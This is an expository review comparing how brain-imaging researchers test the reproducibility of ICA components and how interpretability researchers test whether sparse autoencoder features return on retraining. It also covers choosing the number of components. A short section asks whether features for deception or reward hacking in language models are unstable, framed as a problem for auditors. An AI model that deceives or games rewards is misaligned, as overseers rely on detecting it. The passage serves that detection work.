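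Many analysts avoid this by keeping one whole run. In *Joint connectivity matrix independent component analysis*, for example, Wu and Calhoun (2022) ran ICA 20 times on data about connections between brain regions and selected the "best run" with a method that Du and colleagues had developed. The method uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the points of a network with the smallest total length. Each point is a run, and the more two runs differ, the longer the link between them. The program follows the links to match components across all the runs, then chooses the run that agrees best with the others.

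Selecting one of the 20 runs gives the analyst a coherent decomposition and avoids an unlucky one, but it does not show which of that run's components are reliable. Himberg and Hyvärinen had already given this warning about choosing the best of several runs by an overall score. Once the other 19 runs are discarded, a component that returned in six runs looks as definite as one that returned in all 20. The analyst can fix this with almost no extra work by publishing each component's index, which the software has already computed.

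Some researchers also claim too much for selecting a representative run. *Explaining cognitive function in multiple sclerosis* (2025) repeated ICA 20 times with random starting points, kept the run closest to the average, and credited this step with "ensuring the generalizability of the method". But all 20 runs used the same brain images, so agreement among them shows only that the result is typical for those images. It doesn't show whether images from other patients would give the same result.

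### Testing on other people and other days

Resampling helps only partly with that question. Since the samples are normally voxels, ICASSO's bootstrap redraws voxels from the same people in the same sessions. In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) set a harder test by resampling people. They used scans of 1,084 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large public brain dataset, and drew 1,084 with replacement for each resample. Each resample therefore contained about 63 percent of the participants on average, some of them more than once. A component that depended on a few unusual participants would tend to vary between resamples. But this test could not expose a component that depended on the project's scanner or processing software, because all participants shared them. Wylie and colleagues still found nuisance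 components when they extracted many components, although the project had already removed known noise from the scans.

Split-half replication is a stricter test because the two analyses share no data. The researcher divides the participants or sessions into two groups, runs ICA on each and looks for matching components. With 75 components in each half, there are 5,625 possible pairs, so some will resemble each other by chance. Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* provides software that estimates which components match across datasets more closely than expected by chance. It can compare halves of one dataset, repeated sessions with one person, or different people.

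Test-retest studies scan the same people again and usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form this is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between repeats)

Resting-state networks are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner without a task. In 2010, Zuo and colleagues reported that these networks had moderate to high test-retest reliability. *ICN_Atlas* reports reliability for individual components, and the most common value across a component's voxels ranged from 0.18 to 0.65. A component covering the visual areas was almost as reliable between sessions (0.59) as within a session (0.61). A cerebellar component and one in the temporal lobe were much less reliable, with values between about 0.2 and 0.44.

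Most of the noise components had similarly low values, but one centered on the venous sinuses, the large veins that drain the brain, scored 0.65 both within and between sessions, as high as any network in the set. Veins stay in the same place from one scan to the next, so an artifact with a fixed anatomical cause can pass a retest on new data.

ICCs also depend on how much people differ, so they don't directly measure whether a component returns. If the variance between people is 6 and the variance between repeats is 4, the ICC is 0.6. If the variance between people is only 1 and the repeats are just as consistent, the ICC drops to 0.2. A network that looks almost the same in everyone can therefore return in every scan and still have a low ICC. The coefficient is most useful for telling people apart, for instance when relating the strength of a network to a symptom.

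### Where the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9 came from

Published analyses often report all this in one sentence that gives the number of reruns and the minimum index. *Mindfulness meditation increases default mode, salience, and central executive network connectivity* is typical, with 75 components, 20 runs and a required index of at least 0.8. A study of stroke patients in therapy for swallowing problems, *Clinical Effects and Differences in Neural Function Connectivity Revealed by MRI*, also used 20 runs but set the threshold at 0.9. It printed the condition as an index below 0.9, apparently by mistake. Aso and colleagues used ten runs, while *Sequential fear generalization and network connectivity in trauma exposed humans* used 50. The check has never been compulsory, and *Neural Modulation in Aversive Emotion Processing* describes it as optional. *SPARK‐ICA* includes it but varies only the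 random start.

Some evidence supports the custom of about 20 reruns. Wylie and colleagues varied the number of resamples from 10 to 100, at model orders of 20 and 70, and found that the distribution of the index across components stabilized by 20 resamples, except for its lowest value. The lowest value belongs to the component that most needs checking, and Wylie and colleagues used 50 resamples in their main analysis without claiming that this was enough to stabilize it. Wei and colleagues found no significant difference in the index between 10 runs and 100, but they had only two people and at most 12 components, so they could easily have missed one. Computing limits may also help explain the custom. According to Aalto University, ICASSO's clustering could handle a pool of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 components, and 20 runs of 75 components make 1,500.

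The cut-offs are harder to defend. Himberg and Hyvärinen plotted the ranked scores and noticed a bend after about the tenth cluster, but they left the choice of cut-off to the user. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, which applied ICA to positron emission tomography (images of a radioactive tracer in the body), adopted a cut-off of 0.8 because earlier work had used it. That precedent doesn't establish how often a component scoring above 0.8 would be spurious. Pendse and colleagues describe RAICAR's threshold as arbitrary and sometimes chosen by eye, and *The human vestibular cortex* kept RAICAR's default correlation of 0.5.

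With 20 runs and an average outside similarity of 0.1, an index of 0.8 means that copies of a component correlate at about 0.89 on average, so two copies typically share about 80 percent of their variance. That is probably enough to locate a network roughly, but it may not be enough to compare patients voxel by voxel, because the remaining 20 percent could be as large as the effect of interest. The cut-off should therefore depend on the claim that the component has to support, rather than being the same for every study.

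The right threshold also depends on what the researcher varied. Random restarts on the same data give high scores almost automatically, while runs on different people give much lower ones, so a threshold of 0.8 may be lenient for restarts and unreachable across people. Pendse and colleagues concluded that the threshold has to come from the data. They pooled the components from all runs, randomly regrouped them into artificial runs, and applied RAICAR's matching. They repeated this many times to find what scores the matching produces when the grouping into runs carries no information. A component's p-value is the share of these scores at least as high as its own.

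In resting scans of 23 people, with one ICA per person, four well-known resting-state networks passed the test. Two others narrowly missed, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.06, and two published networks did not appear reproducible at all. With group ICA on 50 random sets of five people, eight well-known networks passed, as did six components seldom listed in the literature. Part of that improvement must come from averaging over five people, which reduces noise. But two random sets of five drawn from the same 23 people share about one person on average, so the 50 analyses were not independent, and the agreement between them somewhat overstates what to expect from a new group.

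This kind of p-value replaces an arbitrary threshold with a defined one, but the test is easy to pass. A significant result shows that a component's copies resemble one another more than randomly grouped components do, and with enough runs even a modest resemblance will be significant. Anyone who wants to use the component to describe a particular person's brain also needs to know how strong the resemblance is.

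## Do the features of a sparse autoencoder return when it is trained again?

Like most ICA algorithms, SAE training starts from a random point and can end in many different local optima. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. This is like varying the starting point but not the data in ICASSO, which is the easiest of the tests that brain imagers use. Even so, most features did not return in the largest SAE they tried.

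### Matching the features of two SAEs

Features come in an arbitrary order, so the first task is to pair them up. The usual measure of how alike two directions a and b are is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it twice, once on the features' encoder directions and once on their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

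A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so two features that just pass the 0.7 threshold are far more similar than chance would explain. They are still far from identical, since they share only about half of their squared length.

In Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 percent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that continues to zero.

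Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description predicted with 86.5 percent accuracy which texts activated it. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second SAE would probably have no comparable feature for those citations.

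Anyone using public SAEs to check stability needs to know how the developers seeded them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between two of them is therefore weak evidence that the same features would return from a different seed.

### Can better training make features consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, responded to an early version of these results by arguing that researchers should measure consistency routinely and can improve it. They adapted a score from the ICA literature. For two dictionaries of n features, it is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

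score = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

On artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80 for agreement between runs. Song and colleagues chose the highest-scoring settings for each type of SAE, so an auditor should expect a lower score without careful tuning.

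This can't be compared directly with 30 or 42 percent, although it looks much better, because it is an average similarity and they are shares of matches. If 70 percent of features have a partner at 0.97 and the rest have one at 0.40, the average is 0.80, even though three features in ten have no real counterpart. To check what low similarity means, Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in a sample of pairs and rate from 1 to 10 how alike the descriptions were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the groups below that averaged between 1.7 and 4.1. About 17 percent of all pairs fell below 0.58.

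The two teams also disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent types, whereas Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than ReLU, even at the same sparsity. Part of the difference may come from averaging the score over all features, since the ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' comparison had many rarely active features that lowered their average. Until someone runs both measures on the same SAEs, a developer cannot cite a dictionary's type as evidence that it is stable.

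### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

A score for a whole dictionary is little help to an auditor who wants to cite one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a reappearance rate for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and a billion tokens of training text. They took one SAE as the anchor and checked, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If Xᵢ is that number, the estimated rate is

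p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. This is also the share of features we would expect to match between two of these SAEs, so it can be compared with the 42 and 30 percent above. It is higher partly because Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to agree. They also studied a different model at a different point in the network.

The average hides a split between most features, which returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group, which returned in almost none. Relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52 percent of the features in this setting were stable and 10 percent were unstable. As they increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then leveled off at about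 8 percent. In other settings it ranged from 0.5 percent in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47 percent in one Pythia SAE, so a figure measured on one model cannot be used for another.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To compare their importance fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

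The automatically generated descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of descriptions for unstable features and 11 percent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to phrases such as "no longer". In a test of 100 features, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features with 88 percent accuracy using only the descriptions.

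### The same plane with different axes

A feature that fails to return may have been an accident of one run. It may also be one of several equally good ways to describe something that is really there, and a rotation in two dimensions shows how. Suppose one SAE has perpendicular features u and v of length one. A second SAE has the same pair turned by an angle θ:

u′ = cos θ · u + sin θ · v
v′ = −sin θ · u + cos θ · v

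Any point a·u + b·v in the plane is also a′·u′ + b′·v′, with

a′ = a cos θ + b sin θ
b′ = −a sin θ + b cos θ

Both SAEs reconstruct the point perfectly, and they give the same measure of how much of the activation lies in the plane, because a² + b² equals a′² + b′². But their active features differ. At θ = 45 degrees, a token with u and v both at strength 1 has u′ at 1.41 and v′ at zero, so an auditor would see two concepts with one SAE and only one concept with the other.

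In this example u and u′ have a cosine of 0.71, so they would just count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. In four dimensions, two sets of features can span the same space without a single match. Suppose one set is the four axes and the other is four mutually perpendicular directions with entries of ±½, such as (½, ½, ½, ½). Each direction in the second set then has a cosine of ±0.5 with every axis, which is below the threshold.

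Sparsity should normally prevent such rotations. If tokens cluster along u and v, the original axes need one active feature per token and the rotated axes need two, so training favors the original. The ambiguity arises when the points have no preferred axes, as in the round cloud formed by two Gaussian sources, which ICA cannot separate, or when a few dimensions contain more concepts than the SAE can separate. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of the second case, with 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time. Those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance.

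The unstable features of GPT-2 show some signs of the same pattern. They occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the space they span in one SAE account for the unstable features of another SAE almost as well as for their own. But the evidence is weaker than in the artificial case because the space is large. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 of the 768 available, and even a random subspace of that size would capture around 60 percent of an average direction's squared length. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one SAE also recognized them about equally well in another, which is harder to explain by the size of the space alone. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that rotation may not explain every unstable feature.

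If rotation is the cause, an auditor might be able to report that an activation has a large component in a certain subspace, and other SAEs would give the same result. But the auditor would have no grounds to single out one feature within that subspace, so the label would have to describe the whole subspace.

### How many retrainings a claim needs

An auditor who cites a feature can retrain the SAE N times and count the matches. If the true reappearance rate is p and the seeds are independent, the probability of a match every time is pᴺ. The values of p that remain plausible at 95 percent confidence are those for which this probability is at least 5 percent, so N matches in N retrainings show that

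p ≥ 0.05^(1/N)

For five matches in five, the bound is about 0.55. Even a feature that returns only half the time would match all five times in one of every 32 attempts, on average. Twenty matches in twenty, the usual number of runs in brain imaging, give a bound of 0.86. Solving pᴺ = 0.05 for N gives the number of retrainings needed for any target rate p.

| Reappearance rate to establish | Retrainings if all match | Retrainings if one fails to match |
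|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |

Even the 95 comparisons on GPT-2 leave some doubt about borderline cases. A feature that matched in 91 of them counts as stable, but its true match rate could be as low as about 0.91.

The auditor can test every cited feature against each retrained SAE, so the number of retrainings needed rises slowly with the number of features. To establish a rate of at least 0.95 for ten features, with no more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong about any of them, the auditor would need 104 retrainings if all ten always match. But the auditor must choose the features before looking at the retrained SAEs, because among thousands of features with a rate of one half, hundreds will match in all five of five retrainings by luck.

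Even a few retrainings are much better than none. Most GPT-2 features were either stable or unstable, so five runs would usually be enough to tell which kind a feature is. If an auditor could assume the same mix of features as in that experiment, a feature that matched in all five runs would be roughly 80 to 90 percent likely to be stable, depending on how the intermediate match rates are spread. The auditor would need evidence from the model under audit to support that assumption, which is a reason to publish the distribution of match rates for the whole dictionary.

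Whether 59 retrainings are practical depends on the model. Gemma Scope contains hundreds of SAEs, according to Liu and Han, so a developer has already trained more than this on models of moderate size. The calculation covers only changes in the random start. To claim that a feature would return with different training text, the auditor also has to change the text between runs.

### More stable dictionaries and what they cost

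Developers can also try to make the features return more often, most simply by choosing a different type of SAE. In the GPT-2 comparison, a ReLU SAE with about as many active features as the TopK SAE had only 0.3 percent unstable features, but it explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK. A JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, explained 88 percent of the variance with 58 active features and had 3.4 percent unstable features.

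In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that retraining must give nearly the same result if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough, and features active on the same token or on two different tokens are close to perpendicular. To bring a TopK SAE nearer to these conditions, they let features take negative values, added a penalty that pushes apart the features that need to be close to perpendicular, and used a more powerful encoder that refines its choice of active features in five steps.

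Nelson and colleagues also measured whether two SAEs activate the same features on the same token, which dictionary scores don't capture. Two SAEs with nearly the same features can still activate different ones. They prove that this can happen even when the dictionaries are identical, because some dictionaries allow several equally accurate sparse descriptions of one activation. After matching the features of two SAEs, they computed the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The results below are for Pythia 160M, with 4,096 features of which 40 are active per token.

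| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Plus the penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Plus the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active features are the same in both SAEs, and 0.63 means about 31. The overlap may be the most important number in the table for an audit, because a finding such as "the guilt feature was active here" is a claim about one passage. The first change alone gave the best stability but about 7 percent more error. The complete version reconstructed best but was slightly less stable than the standard SAE, although its overlap was almost perfect on one artificial dataset. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is that the complete version is hard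 to train. The word "identifiable" fits the theory better than these results, because no version on Pythia had both lower error and better stability than the standard SAE.

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary more directly by requiring each feature direction to be a weighted average of data points. This leaves training less freedom to settle on different directions each time it is run. Fel and colleagues tested the method on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and could not get competitive reconstruction, so its usefulness for auditing language models remains unproven.

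In a third approach, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAE training runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on two of four standard benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two, which both test interventions.

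Making a dictionary of the most common features requires training all the source SAEs. The dictionary also leaves out any features that only a few runs discover, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a concept is absent, though a good one for claims about the features it contains.

### Neurons and ICA as alternatives

Some researchers now avoid the problem by going back to individual neurons, the units that the network computes. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of those in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated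 concepts at once. Neurons require no fitting, so two auditors of the same model will examine the same ones. The auditors can still disagree about how to label them, and if a concept is spread over many neurons, they have to decide which neurons belong together.

Liu and Han applied ICA itself to language models. On a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, a standard program converged in only two of 12 layers. A few tokens with extremely large activations disturbed the fit, so Liu and Han scaled every activation to the same length. They also relaxed the strict rule for accepting a result, which requires every component to have settled. The new rule accepts a layer if at least 95 percent of its components have settled, and flags any that have not. Otherwise, the program halves the number of components and starts again. With these changes, it accepted ten layers.

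Many of the ICA components lie close to SAE features, but others have no good match. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute and complements an SAE. Their annotators examined random samples of components from three models and found readable patterns of word form, syntax and topic.

The convergence flags are useful, but they describe a single run. Another random start could converge just as well on different components. An auditor who takes "accepted" to mean "reproducible" would make the mistake that ICASSO was designed to prevent.

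Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) compared separate ICA runs in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, using a modified version of ICASSO. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and fitted ICA to English sentences and their translations. They ran it eight times for each combination of four models and ten languages, with 32 components per run, and checked whether the component that best separated the two languages came back. It did so reliably in all ten languages for two models, and in nine and seven languages for the other two. In one of the failures, six runs agreed on one component and the other two agreed on another, as one would expect if the algorithm had found two local optima. The test covers only the most prominent component of each fit, so the weaker ones could be much less stable.

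### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, a feature's failure to return when the SAE is retrained is not a defect, because an SAE can learn many workable dictionaries.

Good benchmark results do not show that an SAE's features would return if it were trained again, because there is good evidence that SAEs with different features can perform about equally well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK-type SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, by the same strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used. Yet after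 5 million tokens, the SAE was already close to the reference both in reconstruction and in detecting a given concept from a single feature.

Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are valuable for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a defined and tested level of stability. Nelson and colleagues go further and argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they cannot both have found the true one. This is slightly too strong, because two SAEs can both describe the same plane correctly, as in the rotation example. But neither auditor could then claim that the model uses the particular axes their SAE found.

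Which view is right depends on what the auditor uses the feature for. A feature does not have to be unique to serve as a lead for human review or to steer the model. If adding a direction to the activations reliably changes the model's behavior, it does so regardless of where the direction came from. But an auditor who uses the feature to claim what the model represented is treating it as a unit of the model's own processing. If that feature appears in one SAE in ten, the auditor has to explain why the other nine describe the same activation without it.

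For searches, instability is a reason to train more SAEs. An auditor who finds nothing with one SAE has searched only one of many possible sets of features. A feature with a reappearance rate of 0.3 is missing from 70 percent of SAEs, but there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of five independent SAEs contains it.

### Are safety-relevant features likely to be unstable?

The concern is that features for deception or reward hacking are rare in ordinary text, and rare features return less often. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also describes rare and context-specific features as the most variable.

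A likely reason is that an SAE has few features for rare topics. In artificial data, Song and colleagues found that the number of features for a group of concepts grows roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. A topic ten times rarer would then get about 1/25 as many features. With so few features, the SAE has to merge or omit concepts, and different runs may merge or omit different ones.

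However, most of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to fragments of words, whereas a feature correctly labeled "deception" should respond to meaning, as stable features more often do. Frequency also doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will return. Similarity varied widely among the rarest features, and Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that were more active than the ones that always returned. Rarity also depends on the text. Reward hacking is rare on web pages but may be common in the transcripts of a model learning to write code, so a developer can make the relevant features more frequent by training the SAE on such transcripts.

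Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of unstable features as an average over ordinary text and found it small. A feature that is active on one token in a million can hardly change that average, even if it determines what the model does on that token. Audits are often concerned with such tokens, so the small average should not reassure auditors.

The results of these experiments are grouped by feature frequency and function, with no separate reappearance rates for safety-relevant features. Measuring those rates would be straightforward for a developer that already selects such features with contrastive pairs, as Anthropic does. It could retrain the SAE 20 times and compare how often each selected feature reappears with how often other features of similar frequency do.

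## How did brain imaging choose the number of components?

Rerunning a decomposition shows how much its components depend on the random start or the sample of data, but every rerun uses the same number of components. In brain imaging this number is called the model order, and the analyst normally sets it before running ICA. PCA first reduces a scan of several hundred time points to q dimensions, and ICA then finds q components in the reduced data. PCA discards weak sources if q is too small, and ICA produces spurious components if q is too large. Researchers first estimated q from the data, and many later used conventional values such as 20 or 70.

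### Estimating the number from the eigenvalues

PCA assigns each dimension an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the data along it. In the noisy model that Beckmann and Smith introduced, noise adds the same variance to every dimension. With unlimited data, the q largest eigenvalues would exceed this noise level and the rest would equal it, so the analyst could find q by counting the eigenvalues above it. In a real scan, the noise eigenvalues differ by chance, and the full list, sorted by size, slopes down without a clear step. Some analysts look for a bend in the slope. Others keep enough dimensions to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 99.9 percent. Beckmann and Smith reject the fixed share because it has no connection to the number of sources.

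Information criteria are more principled. They score each candidate order k by how badly a model with k sources fits, plus a penalty for its number of parameters, and the analyst takes the k with the lowest score. One of the most popular is minimum description length (MDL):

MDL(k) = −(n/2)(p − k) log(G/A) + (m/2) log n
m = 1 + pk − k(k − 1)/2

As before, p is the number of time points and n is the number of voxels. G and A are the geometric and arithmetic means of the p − k smallest eigenvalues, and m is the number of free parameters. G and A are equal only when all of these eigenvalues are equal, so the first term is zero if the leftover dimensions look like pure noise, and it grows as the eigenvalues become more unequal. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has the same form but, on this scale, its penalty for each parameter is 1 instead of half of log n. For 10,000 voxels the MDL penalty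 is 4.6 per parameter, so AIC tends to allow more components.

In a toy scan with four time points and eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1.1 and 0.9, the scores depend on how many voxels produced the eigenvalues.

| Order k | MDL with 100 voxels | MDL with 10,000 voxels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 3,521 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 923 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 87 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 46 |

With 100 voxels, MDL selects two sources because the gap between the eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.9 is small enough to be chance. With 10,000 voxels, noise eigenvalues should be almost equal, so the same gap leads MDL to select three sources.

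Beckmann and Smith preferred a Bayesian method that estimates the model evidence, which is the probability of the data given q components, averaged over all possible values of the other parameters. A larger model can fit more datasets but has to spread its probability over all of them, so the average penalizes complexity without a separate term. Nobody can compute the evidence exactly for a scan, so they used the Laplace approximation, which is accurate when most of the probability lies around a single peak. Their formula assumes Gaussian sources, although ICA works only if the sources are not Gaussian. This mismatch seemed to do little harm when they tested the method on ten non-Gaussian sources in 180 dimensions of noise. Noise that was correlated over time caused more errors, because it produced additional large eigenvalues that the method counted as sources.

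### Why smooth scans inflate the estimate

All these formulas treat voxels as independent samples, but neighboring voxels are correlated because the scanner blurs the image and researchers usually smooth it further to suppress noise. If 10,000 smooth voxels hold only as much information as 100 independent ones, the first column of the table applies, but the formula uses the second and counts a source that does not exist.

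Beckmann and Smith corrected their eigenvalues using a result from random matrix theory, which also gives an idea of the scale of the problem. If the noise has a variance of one, its eigenvalues fall roughly between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))², where p is the number of time points and n is the number of independent voxels. For 180 time points and 20,000 independent voxels, that range is 0.82 to 1.20. If smoothing leaves the equivalent of 1,000 independent voxels, the range widens to about 0.33 to 2.03, and a criterion based on the narrower range will count many noise dimensions as signal.

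In 2007 Li, Adalı and Calhoun proposed a correction that thins out the voxels until the remaining ones are nearly independent. Keeping every third voxel in each direction, for example, leaves one in 27. They estimated the entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable a voxel's value is when its neighbors are known. They stopped thinning when this rate reached about the level expected of independent samples, then applied the information criteria to the thinned data. GIFT, a widely used program for group ICA, adopted the procedure for its default estimate. But in *An Empirical Comparison of Information-Theoretic Criteria*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2011) still judged that nobody had fully investigated how the criteria compare under fMRI conditions.

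### Ten components or 170 from the same scans

*Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis* (Majeed and Avison, 2014) compared AIC, MDL, a third information criterion and the Laplace method with a test based on stability. The stability test runs PCA on a whole scan and on 100 random samples, each with about a third of the scan's images, and measures how consistently each principal component reappears in the samples. As a null control, the analyst puts pure Gaussian noise through the same filtering, blurring and resampling, and counts only components of the real scan that are significantly more stable than the first component of the noise.

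Majeed and Avison first tested the methods on artificial scans that contained 15 sources. The Laplace method came closest to 15 on average, but its estimates varied widely from one scan to the next. The stability test was the most consistent: the middle half of its estimates never spanned more than one component. The methods counted too few sources when the data were noisy. Majeed and Avison then removed all fluctuations faster than 0.1 hertz, a common step in research on the resting brain. After this filtering, the four methods other than the stability test greatly overestimated the number of sources in noisy scans, because filtering makes successive noise values resemble each other. The stability test's estimates hardly changed, because the noise it used had gone through the same filter.

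The disagreement was even larger on real data. Majeed and Avison scanned two anesthetized squirrel monkeys while a probe vibrated against two of their fingertips. The stability test found about 10 components. The default estimates of two standard programs, one of them GIFT's MDL, ranged from about 50 to about 170. For one animal, the MDL score had a dip between 11 and 15 components, but its lowest value was beyond 160. Both methods estimate the number from the data, yet an analyst who relied on a program's default could have extracted up to about 17 times as many components as one who used the stability test.

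To find out which choice was better, they added a weak activation, 0.4 percent above baseline, to real resting scans. ICA recovered it well at order 10, but no component matched it at any order below 9. At order 50, it was split between two components, although every voxel in the activated area had received the same signal. Someone who didn't know this could have reported the two maps as separate functional subdivisions.

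This experiment shows that both errors occur, but it doesn't show that the monkey's brain has ten sources. The experiment used one planted signal in one slice, and some orders between 10 and 50 might have recovered it just as well. The stability test's estimate also depends on the data used. In artificial data, it rose from about 11 for a single run to about 19 for several runs joined end to end, apparently because each run had some unique sources.

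### How 20 and 70 became conventions

While statisticians compared criteria, most users settled on round numbers. Analyses with about 20 components produce the large networks that the field already knew, such as the visual network and the default mode network, a group of regions more active when a person is not attending to an outside task. In *Functional segmentation of the brain cortex using high model order group PICA* (2009), Kiviniemi, Starck and colleagues noted that earlier work had distinguished up to 12 resting-state networks, and used 70 components to divide the cortex more finely. In 2010 Abou-Elseoud and colleagues found that large networks split into smaller ones as the number of components rose, and that beyond about 70 the components became less repeatable.

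Later researchers cited these results instead of making their own estimates. *Insular dysfunction within the salience network is associated with severity of symptoms*, a study of depression, used 75 components. It cited Abou-Elseoud and colleagues for a value near 70, and followed Allen and colleagues, who had extracted 75 components from 603 people and put maps of 28 networks online. *Coactivation pattern analysis reveals altered salience network dynamics in children*, a study of autism, used 100 components, on the grounds that fewer do not always separate networks and more can divide them too finely. Aso and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise and called choosing the number to suit the study's goal "a widely accepted strategy".

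Some studies still estimated the number of components statistically. *Abnormal Dynamic Functional Connectivity in Patients With End-Stage Renal Disease* used MDL and obtained 23 components, though it also defended a low order because the results fit earlier maps of the brain better. In *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data*, two estimates based on the entropy rate came to about 72 and 77. The researchers used these only as the starting point for a search. They ran ICA 300 times at every fifth order from 25 to 110, compared the runs for consistency, and used 100 components for the group analysis.

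Ambrosi, Lancione and three colleagues explain in *Robustness, spatial detail, and pitfalls of fixed ICA dimensionality* (2026) that researchers often avoid estimating the number of components automatically because comparing people, groups or studies is impractical when each has a different number. Running FSL's ICA program twice on the same data with the same settings can also slightly change the estimate, according to *ICA and Dual Regression*, a course exercise for this widely used software package.

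Using a conventional number of components, such as 20, ignores how many the data can support. Ambrosi and Lancione scanned 13 volunteers for six minutes each at three field strengths: 1.5, 3 and 7 tesla. Stronger magnets give a clearer signal and allow smaller voxels, and the automatic estimate of the number of components was consistently higher at higher field strength. Part of the increase from 1.5 to 3 tesla may come from having more images, since the 1.5 tesla scanner recorded 120 and the other two recorded 180. The number of images cannot explain a difference between 3 and 7 tesla. Extracting 20 components at every strength gives comparable lists but may lose the extra detail that stronger magnets provide.

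The convention can also lead to circular reasoning. If a researcher chooses 20 components because that number yields the familiar networks, finding those networks is not evidence that 20 was the right number.

### From 2 components to 300

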